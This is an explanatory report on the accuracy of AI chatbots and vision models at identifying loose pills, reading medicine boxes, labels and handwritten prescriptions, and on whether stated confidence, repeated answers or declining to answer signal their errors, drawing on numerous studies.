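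The researchers ran the test twice with GPT-4 in December 2023, and twice each with an older version of GPT-4 and with GPT-4o in August 2024. All six runs got the same 22 medicines right and the same three wrong. (In the table, ER stands for extended release.)

| Medicine | True imprint | Imprint as ChatGPT read it | Answer in December 2023 | Answer in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrochlorothiazide 50 mg | TEVA 2089 | TEVA 2003 | Hydrochlorothiazide 25 mg | Hydrochlorothiazide 25 mg |
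| Nifedipine ER 90 mg | NF 06 | NF 05 | Metformin ER 500 mg | Nifedipine 5 mg |
| Spironolactone 25 mg | 660 | 550 | Naproxen sodium 550 mg | Diclofenac sodium 550 mg |

These answers come from the paper's own table, although its text says that every version mistook the nifedipine for metformin.

Any of these errors could matter. Someone who believed the hydrochlorothiazide tablet contained 25 mg might take two to get 50 mg, doubling the intended dose. Nifedipine lowers blood pressure, while metformin treats diabetes. Naproxen and diclofenac are painkillers that can harm damaged kidneys, so a kidney patient who mistook a necessary medicine for one of them might throw it away.

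When the researchers typed in the true imprint, ChatGPT identified all three medicines correctly, which suggests that its errors came mainly from misreading the photographs. Sheikh and colleagues describe the hydrochlorothiazide imprint as hard to read. OpenAI's service at the time shrank photographs of this size to about a quarter of their width, which may have made the imprint even harder to read.

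But misreading doesn't explain every error in the table. ChatGPT read "NF 05" on the same tablet in both years, yet it named two different drugs, and at most one of them can be right for a tablet with that code and appearance. Diclofenac tablets usually contain no more than 100 mg, so "diclofenac sodium 550 mg" suggests that the model read the number on the tablet as its strength. A proper drug database probably wouldn't list such a product. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to use the web, but it seems not to have reliably looked up the code.

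A patient could have caught all three misreadings by comparing the imprint in the reply with the one on the tablet. Asking again would not have helped, because repeated queries over eight months produced the same misreading each time.

### From one pill to five

Getting 22 of 25 medicines right is an accuracy of 88%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 96%. Repeating the test six times doesn't narrow the interval much, because the runs used the same 25 medicines and produced the same errors.

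People often have several loose pills to identify, for example after emptying a weekly pill box. If a chatbot is right 88% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes at least one error in a set of five is

1 − 0.88⁵ = 47%.

A chatbot that is 96% accurate on each pill would have an 18% chance of misidentifying at least one of five pills. At 70% accuracy, the chance would be 83%. To get all five right 95% of the time, a chatbot would need to be about 99% accurate on each pill.

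Real errors are probably not independent, because a dim photograph makes every imprint in it harder to read. At the same average accuracy, fewer sets of pills would contain an error than if errors were independent, but those that did would often contain more than one.

The 88% may also be too high for pictures taken at home. All 25 medicines came from a hospital pharmacy, each from a single manufacturer, and the photographs were close to ideal. Most of the medicines were prescription products, and none were vitamins. But several current models receive much more detail from a photograph than GPT-4o did, and they may read imprints better. The result therefore can't be used as an error rate for the chatbots of December 2026.

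### A correct reading and the wrong drug

In March 2026 the journalist Jennifer Bresnick described a different kind of error in DHInsights' *One pill, three chatbots, four answers*. Her bottle was labelled citalopram 40 mg, an antidepressant, but the tablets were round and white instead of brown and oblong as she expected. She sent a photograph to ChatGPT, which correctly read "IG" on one side and "208" on the other but wrongly identified the tablets as ibuprofen 800 mg.

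Claude did not recognise that the two tablets in Bresnick's photograph were the same medicine, one showing its front and the other its back. It suggested atenolol 25 mg, a heart drug, but said it couldn't tell from the picture. After a second photograph it suggested ibuprofen 200 mg. Google's AI summary correctly named citalopram 40 mg, but Bresnick had typed in the imprint instead of sending the picture, so Google's system did not have to read the tablet.

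When she told ChatGPT about Google's answer, it replied that Google was wrong and that citalopram tablets in the United States do not carry that imprint. Her pharmacist confirmed that the tablets were citalopram 40 mg by showing her the bottle they had come from. She missed only one dose. All the chatbots had told her not to take unfamiliar pills and to ask a pharmacist.

The article covers one person and one kind of pill, and it doesn't give the versions of the chatbots she used, so it can't show how common such errors are. ChatGPT and Claude later replied that they had matched the imprint from memory without checking a database. That is plausible, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

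The case shows why comparing imprints is not enough. ChatGPT read the tablet's imprint correctly but matched it to the wrong drug. In the Mayo Clinic test, by contrast, ChatGPT misread the imprints of the three medicines it got wrong, and it found the right drug once it had the right code. A patient therefore needs both to compare the imprint in the reply with the tablet and to look up the imprint in a pill database that doesn't depend on the chatbot.

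The leaflet that comes with a medicine can sometimes serve as a second check, because many leaflets describe the colour, shape and imprint. *Assessment of the Quality of Saudi Patient Information Leaflets* (2022) found that these descriptions are not always right, particularly for tablets. A mismatch is a reason to ask a pharmacist, but it doesn't prove that the pharmacy supplied the wrong drug. The same generic medicine can also look different from one manufacturer to another.

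### What the newer studies tested

Controlled tests of consumer chatbots on loose pills seem to have remained rare in 2025 and 2026, whether or not the chatbot had access to the web or a drug database. Most recent research concerns software built only to recognise medicines. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) reviewed 91 studies published since 2016 on such software. Few of them tested the software on outside data or on medicines missing from its training data, and few tried it in clinical use.

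Those gaps matter because accuracy can fall sharply outside the laboratory. In *Code-Based Versus AutoML Methods for Pill Recognition in Clinical Settings* (2026), Ashraf, Rádli and colleagues trained four systems on up to 26,880 photographs of 30 medicines common in Hungary. On new photographs taken under the same conditions as the training photographs, the fully trained systems were between 80.83% and 91.60% accurate. Pharmacists at three hospitals then photographed the same 30 medicines during their ordinary work, with their own equipment and lighting. On these photographs, accuracy ranged from 20.62% to 90%, depending on the system and the hospital.

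The systems also failed in different ways. When Amazon's system named a pill, it was right at least 92% of the time, but in the worst case it failed to detect 74% of the pills. That makes it nearly useless for sorting a full pill box. But a missing answer is usually safer for a patient than a wrong name, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

The hospital task was easier than identifying a pill from a patient's photograph, because each system had only 30 medicines to choose from. Ashraf and colleagues point out that hospital staff filling pill boxes usually need to confirm that a pill is the expected one, not identify an unknown pill. Patients who know their prescriptions could ask a chatbot to do the same, but naming the expected drug can bias its answer toward that drug. It is safer to ask the chatbot to read the imprint first, then compare its answer with the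 prescription.

The imprint is also the part of a pill most easily hidden or worn away. *CNN-Based Automatic Tablet Classification Using a Vibration-Controlled Bowl Feeder* (2025) describes a machine that sorts tablets with an overall accuracy of 88.8%. It misclassified up to 55% of tablets whose marked side faced down or whose imprint had worn away. Photographing both sides of a tablet captures the marked side, but this helps only if the chatbot treats both pictures as showing the same medicine.

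### A system that searches a database

Heo and colleagues' software identifies a pill in separate steps, which a chatbot combines. One neural network finds each character on the pill and records its position. A second network classifies the shape, the colour and whether the pill is a tablet or a capsule. A small language model, trained on imprints, then corrects the characters and their order. In one example, the first network produced "IKOIM" and the language model corrected it to "M10" on one side and "KI" on the other. Finally, the software scores every pill in the database by how closely it matches the photographed pill.

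The score has a maximum of 3, with a third of a point each for shape, colour and form and up to two points for the imprint. If the software detects an orange square tablet marked "M10" and "KI", a pink square tablet with the same imprint would score 2.67, while an orange square tablet marked "M10SPC" would score 2.08. The software would pick the pink one. This weighting is based on the assumption that poor lighting is more likely to have changed the colour than several characters of the imprint.

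Correcting the imprint raised accuracy on the Korean pills from 74.4% to 85.7% and on American pills by about three percentage points. The correction could presumably also change a rare imprint into a more common one.

| Pictures tested | First choice correct (%) | Correct pill among first three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12,517 Korean reference pictures | 85.65 | 92.35 |
| 2,887 American reference pictures | 74.46 | 88.70 |
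| 1,000 American consumer-quality photographs | 78.0 | 89.1 |

The software's training data included no pictures of the pills in the first two sets, but it included one reference picture of each pill in the third. The photographs in the third set varied in lighting and position.

The 78% for consumer photographs can't be ranked against ChatGPT's 88% because the tests are too different. Heo and colleagues tested a thousand pills, including many that few people take, while the Mayo Clinic team tested 25 common ones. ChatGPT's interval of 70% to 96% also includes 78%. If the first choice is right for 78% of pills, and errors are again independent, at least one first choice would be wrong in 71% of sets of five. A specialised system is therefore not necessarily accurate enough to use unsupervised.

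The software's main advantage is that a person can check its results more easily. Every candidate is a real product with a recorded imprint, so the software can't invent a strength that nobody sells. An app could show the three best matches next to their reference pictures and let the user compare them with the pill. But for about one in nine of the consumer photographs, the right pill was not among the three, and a user who expected to find it there might settle for the closest match. The developers can also add a newly approved medicine to the database without retraining the software. The version they tested could not read symbols or most lower-case letters, which some imprints contain.

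Neither study gave the same pictures to pharmacists, so how far the systems fall short of a professional is unknown. Pharmacists don't identify every loose pill either. Heo and colleagues cite earlier research in which university hospital pharmacists spent about 20 hours a month identifying medicines. Using conventional search tools, they failed to identify about a quarter of them, partly because some pills were broken. Bresnick's pharmacist had the original bottle to help.

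### What a photograph cannot settle

Even a correct reading of the imprint shows only what a tablet is supposed to contain. *Bromazolam Tablet Quantification and Analysis of Post‐Mortem Cases* (2026) describes 20 batches of tablets that contained bromazolam, a sedative that is not a licensed medicine. People had submitted them to the University of Bath and to MANDRAKE, a drug-testing service in Manchester. Eleven batches directly imitated licensed products containing alprazolam or diazepam, such as Xanax.

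If a chatbot read "Xanax" on one of these tablets and replied that it contained alprazolam, it would have read the imprint correctly and matched it to the right drug, but its answer would still be wrong. Neither a second model nor a database search would reveal the error, because only a chemical test could show what was in the tablet. All 20 batches contained bromazolam, so they don't show what share of tablets marked "Xanax" are fake. The risk depends heavily on where the tablet came from, which a photograph doesn't show.

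European regulators rely on packaging to detect fakes. Since February 2019, most prescription medicines have had to carry a unique barcode and an anti-tampering device on their outer packaging, according to the European Medicines Agency's *New safety features for medicines sold in the EU*. The device shows whether anybody has opened or altered the package since it left the manufacturer, but a loose pill has neither the device nor the barcode.

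Unmarked tablets have no imprint to look up. Six of the 20 bromazolam batches were plain blue or white tablets with no identifying marks. A plain tablet can also be legitimate. *Packaging and Labeling of Pharmaceutical Products Obtained from the Internet* (2011) pictures an unmarked tablet of sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, which came from India and appeared to be from a genuine manufacturer. According to the trade publication World Pharma Today, a pill without an imprint in the United States might be a vitamin, a foreign medicine, an illegal drug or a sweet. The only sound answer to a photograph of a plain white tablet is that it can't be identified by its appearance. The Mayo Clinic test included no unmarked pills, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have given that answer.

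A damaged tablet can be just as hard to identify. One broken along its score line may show only half of the imprint, and those characters may fit several products. A chatbot may fill in the missing characters with the most likely ones, and the user doesn't have the other half to check them against.

A loose pill also lacks the expiry date and batch number printed on its container, and a patient needs the batch number to find out whether a recall applies. A photograph can't show how the pill was stored, and a tablet spoiled by heat or damp may look normal. A model could therefore identify the name and strength correctly even though the pill is unfit to take.

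## Tests on medicine packaging, labels and prescriptions

Models can identify a medicine more easily from a photograph of its box than from one of a loose pill. The box is usually printed with the brand name, active ingredient, strength and form (tablet, capsule or syrup), so the model can read the name instead of working it out from the pill's imprint. The user can also check the model's transcription against the box.

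Misread letters in words are easier to correct than misread characters in codes or numbers. If a model gets one letter of "amoxicillin" wrong, the word is still recognisable, and a model that has seen it many times in training will probably correct it. A misread strength is harder to notice because "50 mg" and "500 mg" both look ordinary, so a model can name a medicine correctly and still get the dose wrong.

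### Twenty boxes and GPT-4o

In July 2024, Bazzari and Bazzari tested GPT-4o on the outer packaging of 20 medicines, including tablets, inhalers, suppositories and an insulin pen (*Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications*, 2024). They photographed the boxes with a 12-megapixel phone camera and compressed the pictures by sending them through WhatsApp, as many people do. They asked GPT-4o what each medicine was, what it was for, how to use it and what side effects to watch for.

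GPT-4o recognised all 20 boxes, including five that did not show the active ingredient. It also recognised four boxes in blurred photographs, though it had already received sharp photographs of two of them. A perfect score on 20 boxes is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. The researchers did not ask for the medicines' strength or score it separately, so the result mainly concerns names and ingredients.

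The researchers scored the written advice from 1 to 4, and it averaged 3.55. Twelve answers got full marks, and most of the others lost points for missing steps or precautions. The advice on the insulin pen got the lowest score, a 2. They judged none of the written answers directly harmful.

GPT-4o did much worse at pictorial instructions. Bazzari and Bazzari asked it for illustrated guides to four of the medicines, and the guides scored 1.5 on average. One showed a person injecting insulin into the hand, and another showed a nasal gel being applied to the face. GPT-4o had recognised all four products, so the errors were in its advice on how to use them.

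The two researchers did the scoring together, with no pharmacist's answers for comparison. They also credited GPT-4o with using reliable sources because, when asked, it listed manufacturers' information and clinical guidelines. But a model can produce such a list without having consulted any of the sources on it.

### Strength and form

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) counts errors in name, strength and directions separately. Ten Australian pharmacists used camera glasses to film simulated interviews about a patient's medicines, with the packs in view. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up 100 of these films, which covered 372 medicines. The researchers repeated the test with only the sound to show how much the video contributed.

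| Detail recorded | Correct with video and sound (%) | Correct with sound only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 98 | 80 |
| Strength and form | 97 | 28 |
| Directions | 99 | 91 |
| Reason for taking it | 99 | 99 |

The model clearly read most of the strengths from the packs. Its mistakes were rare, but they looked plausible. It recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. It also recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin, which replaces a prostate drug with a bladder drug. It wrongly called another product "slow-release". This matters because a slow-release tablet can hold a whole day's dose, and crushing it may release the dose all at once. In 10 of the 16 cases where the model recorded a wrong name, strength or form, the product had two active ingredients.

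Conditions were close to ideal, with good light, new labels and mostly common medicines. Even so, accuracy on strength and form ranged from 86% to 100% depending on which pharmacist filmed the packs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the pharmacists' handling caused the difference, but a patient filming at home may well get less accurate results than a pharmacist.

Blister packs are probably harder to read than boxes, because foil reflects light and cutting the strip can remove half the name. There are few controlled tests of current vision-language models on blister packs. *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification* (Thetbanthad, Sathanarugsawait and Praneetpolgrang, 2025) describes an older Taiwanese classifier that identified 96% of blister packs from the back but confused similar-looking packs from the front, such as those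 of Ritalin, a stimulant, and atenolol, a heart drug. *A hybrid deep learning–based OCR model for handwritten medical prescriptions* (2026) describes a system that read both prescriptions and packaging, but the study pooled the results, so it gives no separate error rate for either.

None of these studies reports an error rate for expiry dates. Manufacturers often emboss the date without ink, which makes it hard to photograph. A model can also read every digit correctly and still give the wrong date, since 05/06/27 means 5 June in Britain and 6 May in the United States.

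### How one decimal point changes a dose tenfold

Suppose a bottle of children's medicine contains 10 mg per mL, and the pharmacy's label reads "Give 0.5 mL" (an invented example). The correct dose is

0.5 mL × 10 mg/mL = 5 mg.

If glare hides the decimal point and the model reads "Give 5 mL", the dose becomes

5 mL × 10 mg/mL = 50 mg.

The parent has little reason to doubt the reply, because 5 mL is a teaspoonful and a common dose. "5 mL" is probably also the more common phrase in the model's training text, so the model may be more likely to give that answer when the label is unclear in the photo.

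Misreading the strength can have the same effect. If the doctor prescribed 5 mg and the model reads a bottle labelled 10 mg per mL as 1 mg per mL, it will calculate a dose of 5 mL instead of 0.5 mL. The arithmetic is right, but the child gets ten times the prescribed dose. Confusing micrograms with milligrams would multiply or divide the dose by a thousand. A handwritten "10U" of insulin, meaning 10 units, can look like 100.

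How often current models make tenfold errors is unknown, because even the studies that score strengths don't report these errors as a separate category.

### Handwritten lists and prescriptions

Models read clear handwriting fairly well. In *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models*, Jacobs, dos Anjos Botas Beca and colleagues (2026) asked 33 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians at a Dutch hospital to copy a list of ten medicines in their normal handwriting. The researchers photographed the lists and gave them to three OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 did best, with a median of 38.5 points out of 40 for names, doses, frequencies and routes (by mouth, for example). It seldom replaced one medicine with another. It misread three of the names on two lists each, and the others less often.

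The directions caused more errors. GPT-4.1 misread the dose or frequency in 3% of simple entries, but in 27% of those that gave specific times and 35% of those that said "as needed". A patient could therefore get the right name for a painkiller but the wrong instructions for when to take it.

A model that misreads a drug's strength can also get its name wrong. In some cases GPT-4.1 read ciprofloxacin 500 mg, an antibiotic, as 30 mg. Ciprofloxacin doesn't come in that strength, and the model wrote gliclazide, a diabetes drug that does. Jacobs and colleagues think the model changed the name to fit the number, but they didn't test that explanation. Gliclazide 30 mg is a real product, so the entry looks plausible to anyone who can't see the original. Gliclazide can lower blood sugar dangerously in someone who doesn't need it.

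Prescriptions from ordinary clinics are harder. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 200 real prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics, three times each. The medicine score in the table covers details such as name, active ingredient, frequency and duration. It penalises missing and invented entries, and gives no credit for entries that are almost right.

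| Model | Medicine score (%) | Invented medicines or wrong ingredients per reading | Blank fields that the model filled in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8 | 1.00 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1 | 0.88 | 17.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5 | 0.74 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1 | 0.92 | 20.7 |

Most of the errors in the third column were wrong active ingredients. Indian doctors usually write only a brand name, so the models had to supply the ingredient from memory. These errors came more from a lack of knowledge than from misreading. ChatGPT's error with the citalopram tablets was similar, because it had read the imprint correctly.

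When an entry was hard to read but a human annotator could read it, the models gave an answer 76% to 81% of the time. Those answers received 58% to 63% of the available credit. A user would get many wrong entries that look just like the right ones.

No pharmacist took the test, so these scores don't show how the models compare with one. Somil and colleagues warn about a model reading 500 where the doctor wrote 50, but their medicine table has no separate column for strength, so it can't show how often models misread it.

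*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) describes a system that runs entirely on a phone. It rejects unclear pictures and drops any medicine that the text it has read doesn't support. The latest version uses a vision-language model with two billion parameters. Across repeated photographs of 15 made-up prescriptions, it found every typed medicine but only 20 of 45 handwritten ones, and it invented none. A patient can notice a missing medicine by counting the entries, which is much easier than spotting a wrong one. But one person did all the handwriting, and Jayaraman developed the system on the same prescriptions, so it may do worse on others.

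An earlier version of the system used a rule to prevent invented numbers. It replaced the dosing frequency and duration given by the model with figures printed close to the medicine's name, but these sometimes belonged to the medicine on the next line. The rule introduced seven of the eight dosing errors that the system made on correctly named medicines.

### Brand names abroad

A brand name can mean different drugs in different countries. Flomax is tamsulosin, a prostate drug, in the United States, but in Italy the name has been used for an anti-inflammatory drug. A model could read an Italian box perfectly and still describe the American product. The active ingredient identifies the drug more reliably than the brand name, if the photograph shows it.

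Bazzari and Bazzari left open whether GPT-4o would recognise local brands, and later evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025) reports that all three chatbots did poorly on Thai questions about identifying drugs and about which dosage forms were available. Each category had only four questions, and none included photographs.

Thetbanthad and colleagues photographed 100 Thai prescription labels from public healthcare facilities, using various phones, angles and lighting. A vision-language model, Qwen2-72b-VL, identified 96 of the medicines correctly. A two-step system, in which separate software read the text and a language model interpreted it, identified all 100. Both had access to reference information that the researchers had compiled for the medicines in their collection, which probably made the task easier than it would be for an ordinary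 chatbot.

Neither the Dutch nor the Thai study tested a model on the same label in several languages, so the difference between their results could come from the handwriting, the medicines or the models as easily as from the language.

### When the user can't read the label

A model's transcription of a medicine box is easy to check only for someone who can read the box. A traveller may not know the script, and a blind person can't compare the transcription with the print. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, 39 of whom said they relied mostly or almost always on AI to read medicine labels. One respondent reported receiving "completely different names of medicines than what is printed on the packet".

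Garg and colleagues also tested four models on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of food, medicines and other household products. GPT-4.1 identified 98% of the products in good photographs, but only 75% in blurred, rotated or badly framed ones and 69% when a photograph had several faults. People could recognise the products in all of these photographs. The researchers scored the type of product, brand and variety, so small print such as doses may be harder for the models to read. Accuracy was also lower for labels on rounded cans, so labels on medicine bottles may also be harder to read.

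Bazzari and Bazzari got a more reassuring result with artificially blurred pictures of four boxes, but four is too few to outweigh this. Blurring also leaves the whole box in the picture, while a badly aimed photograph may cut off the medicine's name.

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's first descriptions of their photographs were nearly always accurate, but when participants asked it to read text or graphics, 54 of 156 replies (35%) contained false information. The errors included wrong medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

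The 35% also covers recipes, letters and other text, so it isn't an error rate for medicine labels alone. The app declined to answer another 28 of these questions, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it tended to give a confident answer instead of declining.

### Correct reading followed by wrong advice

A system can transcribe a label perfectly and still give poor advice, so a high score for naming medicines is little guide to the quality of its explanations. On the Thai labels, the explanations were weaker than the names. They scored 0.83 out of 1 for factual correctness with the two-step system and 0.69 with the vision-language model that had named 96 medicines correctly. These scores came from automatic comparison with reference answers, so they don't show how many explanations would have harmed a patient.

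The prescription itself may also be wrong, and a model that reads it accurately will then repeat the error. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (2026) tested how well five models caught such errors. Of 94 errors in usage and dosage, DeepSeek found 79% and ChatGPT 45%, with the other three in between. ChatGPT also noticed only about a fifth of the medicines that didn't fit the patient's diagnosis. Patients usually photograph the label without the diagnosis, so a chatbot would be even less likely to notice the wrong medicine.

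## Whether confidence, explanations or repeated answers reveal an error

Anyone who can read a medicine box can check a chatbot's transcription of it in a few seconds, but most answers about pictures can't be checked this way. Suppose someone types, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and later photographs a brown mark on their calf and asks, "Is this anything to worry about?" Both answers depend on the same four steps, but the user can check far more of them for the typed question.

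### A drug interaction and a mark on the skin

Users can reread a typed question and correct a misspelt name, but when they upload a photograph, the image on their screen doesn't show how much of its detail reached the model. A confident description of the photograph doesn't prove that the upload worked.

The model then has to pick out the relevant features. In the typed question the user supplied them as two drug names, but the model has to find them itself in the photograph. It might reply that the mark is symmetrical, has a regular border and is a single shade of brown. The user can compare this description with their own leg, although most patients couldn't check a description of an X-ray. Even so, the user may not know how irregular a border has to be before it matters, and may overlook a second shade that a dermatologist would notice.

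The third step is the conclusion. If the model replies that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, the user can search for the two names together or read the leaflet in the ibuprofen box, which usually warns people on blood thinners. If the model replies that the mark is a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth common in older people, the user can look that up too, and will find accurate descriptions and probably a picture that resembles the mark on their leg. This confirms that the condition is harmless, but not that the user has it, because some melanomas look much like seborrhoeic keratoses.

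A pharmacist can confirm the last step, the advice to avoid ibuprofen, over the phone. For the mark, the advice might be that it needs no treatment, which is correct for a seborrhoeic keratosis. The user could find the same advice about seborrhoeic keratoses on a medical website, even if the mark is a melanoma.

An answer about a mark on someone's skin is harder to check than one about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, mainly because no leaflet or website describes that particular mark. The user can only compare the answer with the mark itself, which takes the skill they lacked when they asked. The answer about ibuprofen and warfarin applies to everyone who takes both drugs, so the user can look it up.

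### Where the difference is smaller

Users can check some claims about a picture without an expert. Printed text is easy to compare with the model's answer, and so are some features of the skin. For example, a user can hold a ruler against a mark that the model describes as 4 mm wide, or look at last year's photographs to see whether the mark has grown.

Text answers can also be wrong in ways that a layperson misses. A search may confirm a general warning but not cover the user's dose or kidney disease, and the user may not think to mention either. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,000 questions that a patient might ask about a written radiology report. The models received only the report's text, not the image. Another model marked the answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of the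 marks. About 98% of the answers about medical terms were accurate and complete, but only 82% were for questions about diagnostic confidence, which require interpretation. A patient could compare the reply with the report and still not notice that the reply had turned a cautious phrase into a firm diagnosis.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini gave a rating of 8 or more to 93.8% of its most serious errors, Claude to 61.5% and Grok to all of its own. These shares alone don't measure how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, because the models may have rated most of their correct answers just as highly. But a patient who trusted ratings of 8 or more would have accepted most of these serious errors.

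Answers about text can be wrong because the model lacks knowledge or context, and a careful user can sometimes find both kinds of error. Answers about pictures can have the same errors, but the model can also misread the picture, and no search will reveal that. A user who can't check the picture has to rely on other signs, such as the model's confidence, its explanation, or whether it gives the same answer twice.

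### How confident errors cost points

The second version of Radiology's Last Exam, RadLE 2.0 (2026), tests confidence directly. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder. Each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if it was right and lost as many if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

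Two readers can have the same accuracy and very different scores under such a rule. Suppose each reads ten cases and gets six right. Full confidence puts 10 points at stake and low confidence 2.5 (the 10 matches RadLE's maximum per case, but the 2.5 is invented). The first reader is fully confident every time and scores

(6 × 10) − (4 × 10) = 20.

The second reader is fully confident about five of the right answers, but unsure about the sixth and about all four wrong ones, and scores

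(5 × 10) + (1 × 2.5) − (4 × 2.5) = 42.5.

If the second reader had said "I don't know" in the five doubtful cases, the score would have been 50, even though only five answers would have been right.

The best models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists but scored well below them, because confident errors lost points. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but Claude Fable 5 scored more points. Each fully confident error lost 10 points, so the 231-point gap between Fable 5 and the radiologists is equivalent to about 23 such errors in 200 cases. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The open models and those with special medical training were the worst at this. They answered nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

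If the scoring rule deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one at every level of confidence, a reader who is 60% sure does best by claiming to be certain. The expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points at full confidence and only 0.5 at low confidence. The rule therefore penalises models that answer when they are probably wrong, but it does less to show whether a model that says it is "90% sure" is right nine times out of ten.

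The radiologists also earned less than half of the available points. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a separate study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly but remained very confident. A confident tone is weak evidence from a person as well, although a doctor can usually order another scan or ask a colleague.

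### Stated confidence compared with consistency

When a patient has a single answer to judge, the model's confidence should be higher if the answer is right than if it is wrong. This matters more to the patient than good calibration, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, published in June 2026, Han, Shin and colleagues tested four models on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with five answer options. Each model answered every case 20 times and gave its confidence as a percentage each time. The researchers compared the percentage in the first reply with the share of the 20 replies that gave the most common answer. They also combined the two measures by multiplying each option's share of the replies by its average stated confidence.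 An option chosen in 12 of 20 replies with an average confidence of 80% would score 48.

The last three columns of the table show how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A figure of 50% is no better than chance.

| Model | First answer right (%) | First stated confidence (%) | Agreement over 20 replies (%) | Both combined (%) |
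|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5 | 53 | 79 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0 | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9 | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6 | 60 | 58 | 63 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and beat the typical human score of 59%, but the confidence it stated in its first reply gave almost no indication of whether its answer was wrong. The consistency of its repeated answers was a much better indicator. For GPT-5 and Claude, stated confidence worked about as well as consistency, and with only 94 cases the small differences could be due to chance. No measure worked well for GPT-4o.

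The models were also poorly calibrated. The confidence they stated in their first reply differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points for GPT-5, 21 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Although Claude had the largest gap, its stated confidence was much better than Gemini's at separating right answers from wrong ones. A patient who knew this could treat a drop in Claude's stated confidence as a sign of possible error, but could not take the figure as the chance that the answer was right.

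Smaller open models have similar problems. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on radiology questions and measured confidence by the agreement among 20 replies. All eight were overconfident. The most accurate, Qwen3-VL-32B, had 65% accuracy and 95% average confidence. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated than smaller ones, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

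Developers can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards by comparing its past confidence with its past accuracy. For medium-sized models on open questions, this reduced the average error in stated confidence from 42 percentage points to about 4. However, the correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. If it turns every 95% into 65%, users learn that the model is less reliable than it seemed, but not which of its answers are wrong. Retraining may do more. In *Just how sure are you?*, Carman (2026) reports that retraining two small models reduced their calibration error by at least 60% and made their confidence at least 26% better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

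### Whether models decline to answer

An answer of "I don't know" is easier to interpret than a percentage. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested how often models give that answer when they should. For one part of the test, they took picture questions from science, engineering and clinical medicine and made about half of them impossible to answer. For example, they blurred, cropped or covered the important part of the picture, or changed the question to ask for something the picture didn't contain.

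With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1.2% of the impossible questions and GPT-5 4.9%. When the prompt warned of consequences for wrong answers, the rates rose to 41.7% and 37.2%. Asking for a confidence rating as well raised them to 56.7% and 42.3%. These stricter prompts also lowered accuracy on the answerable questions, from 60.7% to 56.7% for Claude and from 68.3% to 60.8% for GPT-5. Telling a chatbot that a wrong answer would do harm therefore probably makes it more cautious, but both models still answered many of the impossible questions.

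Both models were better at declining to answer when the picture or text was missing than when it was damaged or contradictory. They tried to make sense of damaged or contradictory material, and this is the case that matters to patients, who rarely send an empty picture. The questions were not mainly medical, though, and both models date from 2025.

Models that receive only text are also reluctant to decline. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 language models written medical questions in which a way of declining replaced the right option. On difficult real cases from the Journal of the American Medical Association, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time. When offered "I don't know" instead, it chose that in only 25% of cases, and when offered "I need assistance", in 20%. Otherwise it picked a wrong diagnosis. The wording matters because choosing "None of the above"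 asserts that the other options are wrong, while choosing either of the other two phrases admits uncertainty. Pictures therefore don't cause this reluctance, but they make the wrong diagnoses harder to notice because the user has fewer ways to check them.

### What an explanation can show

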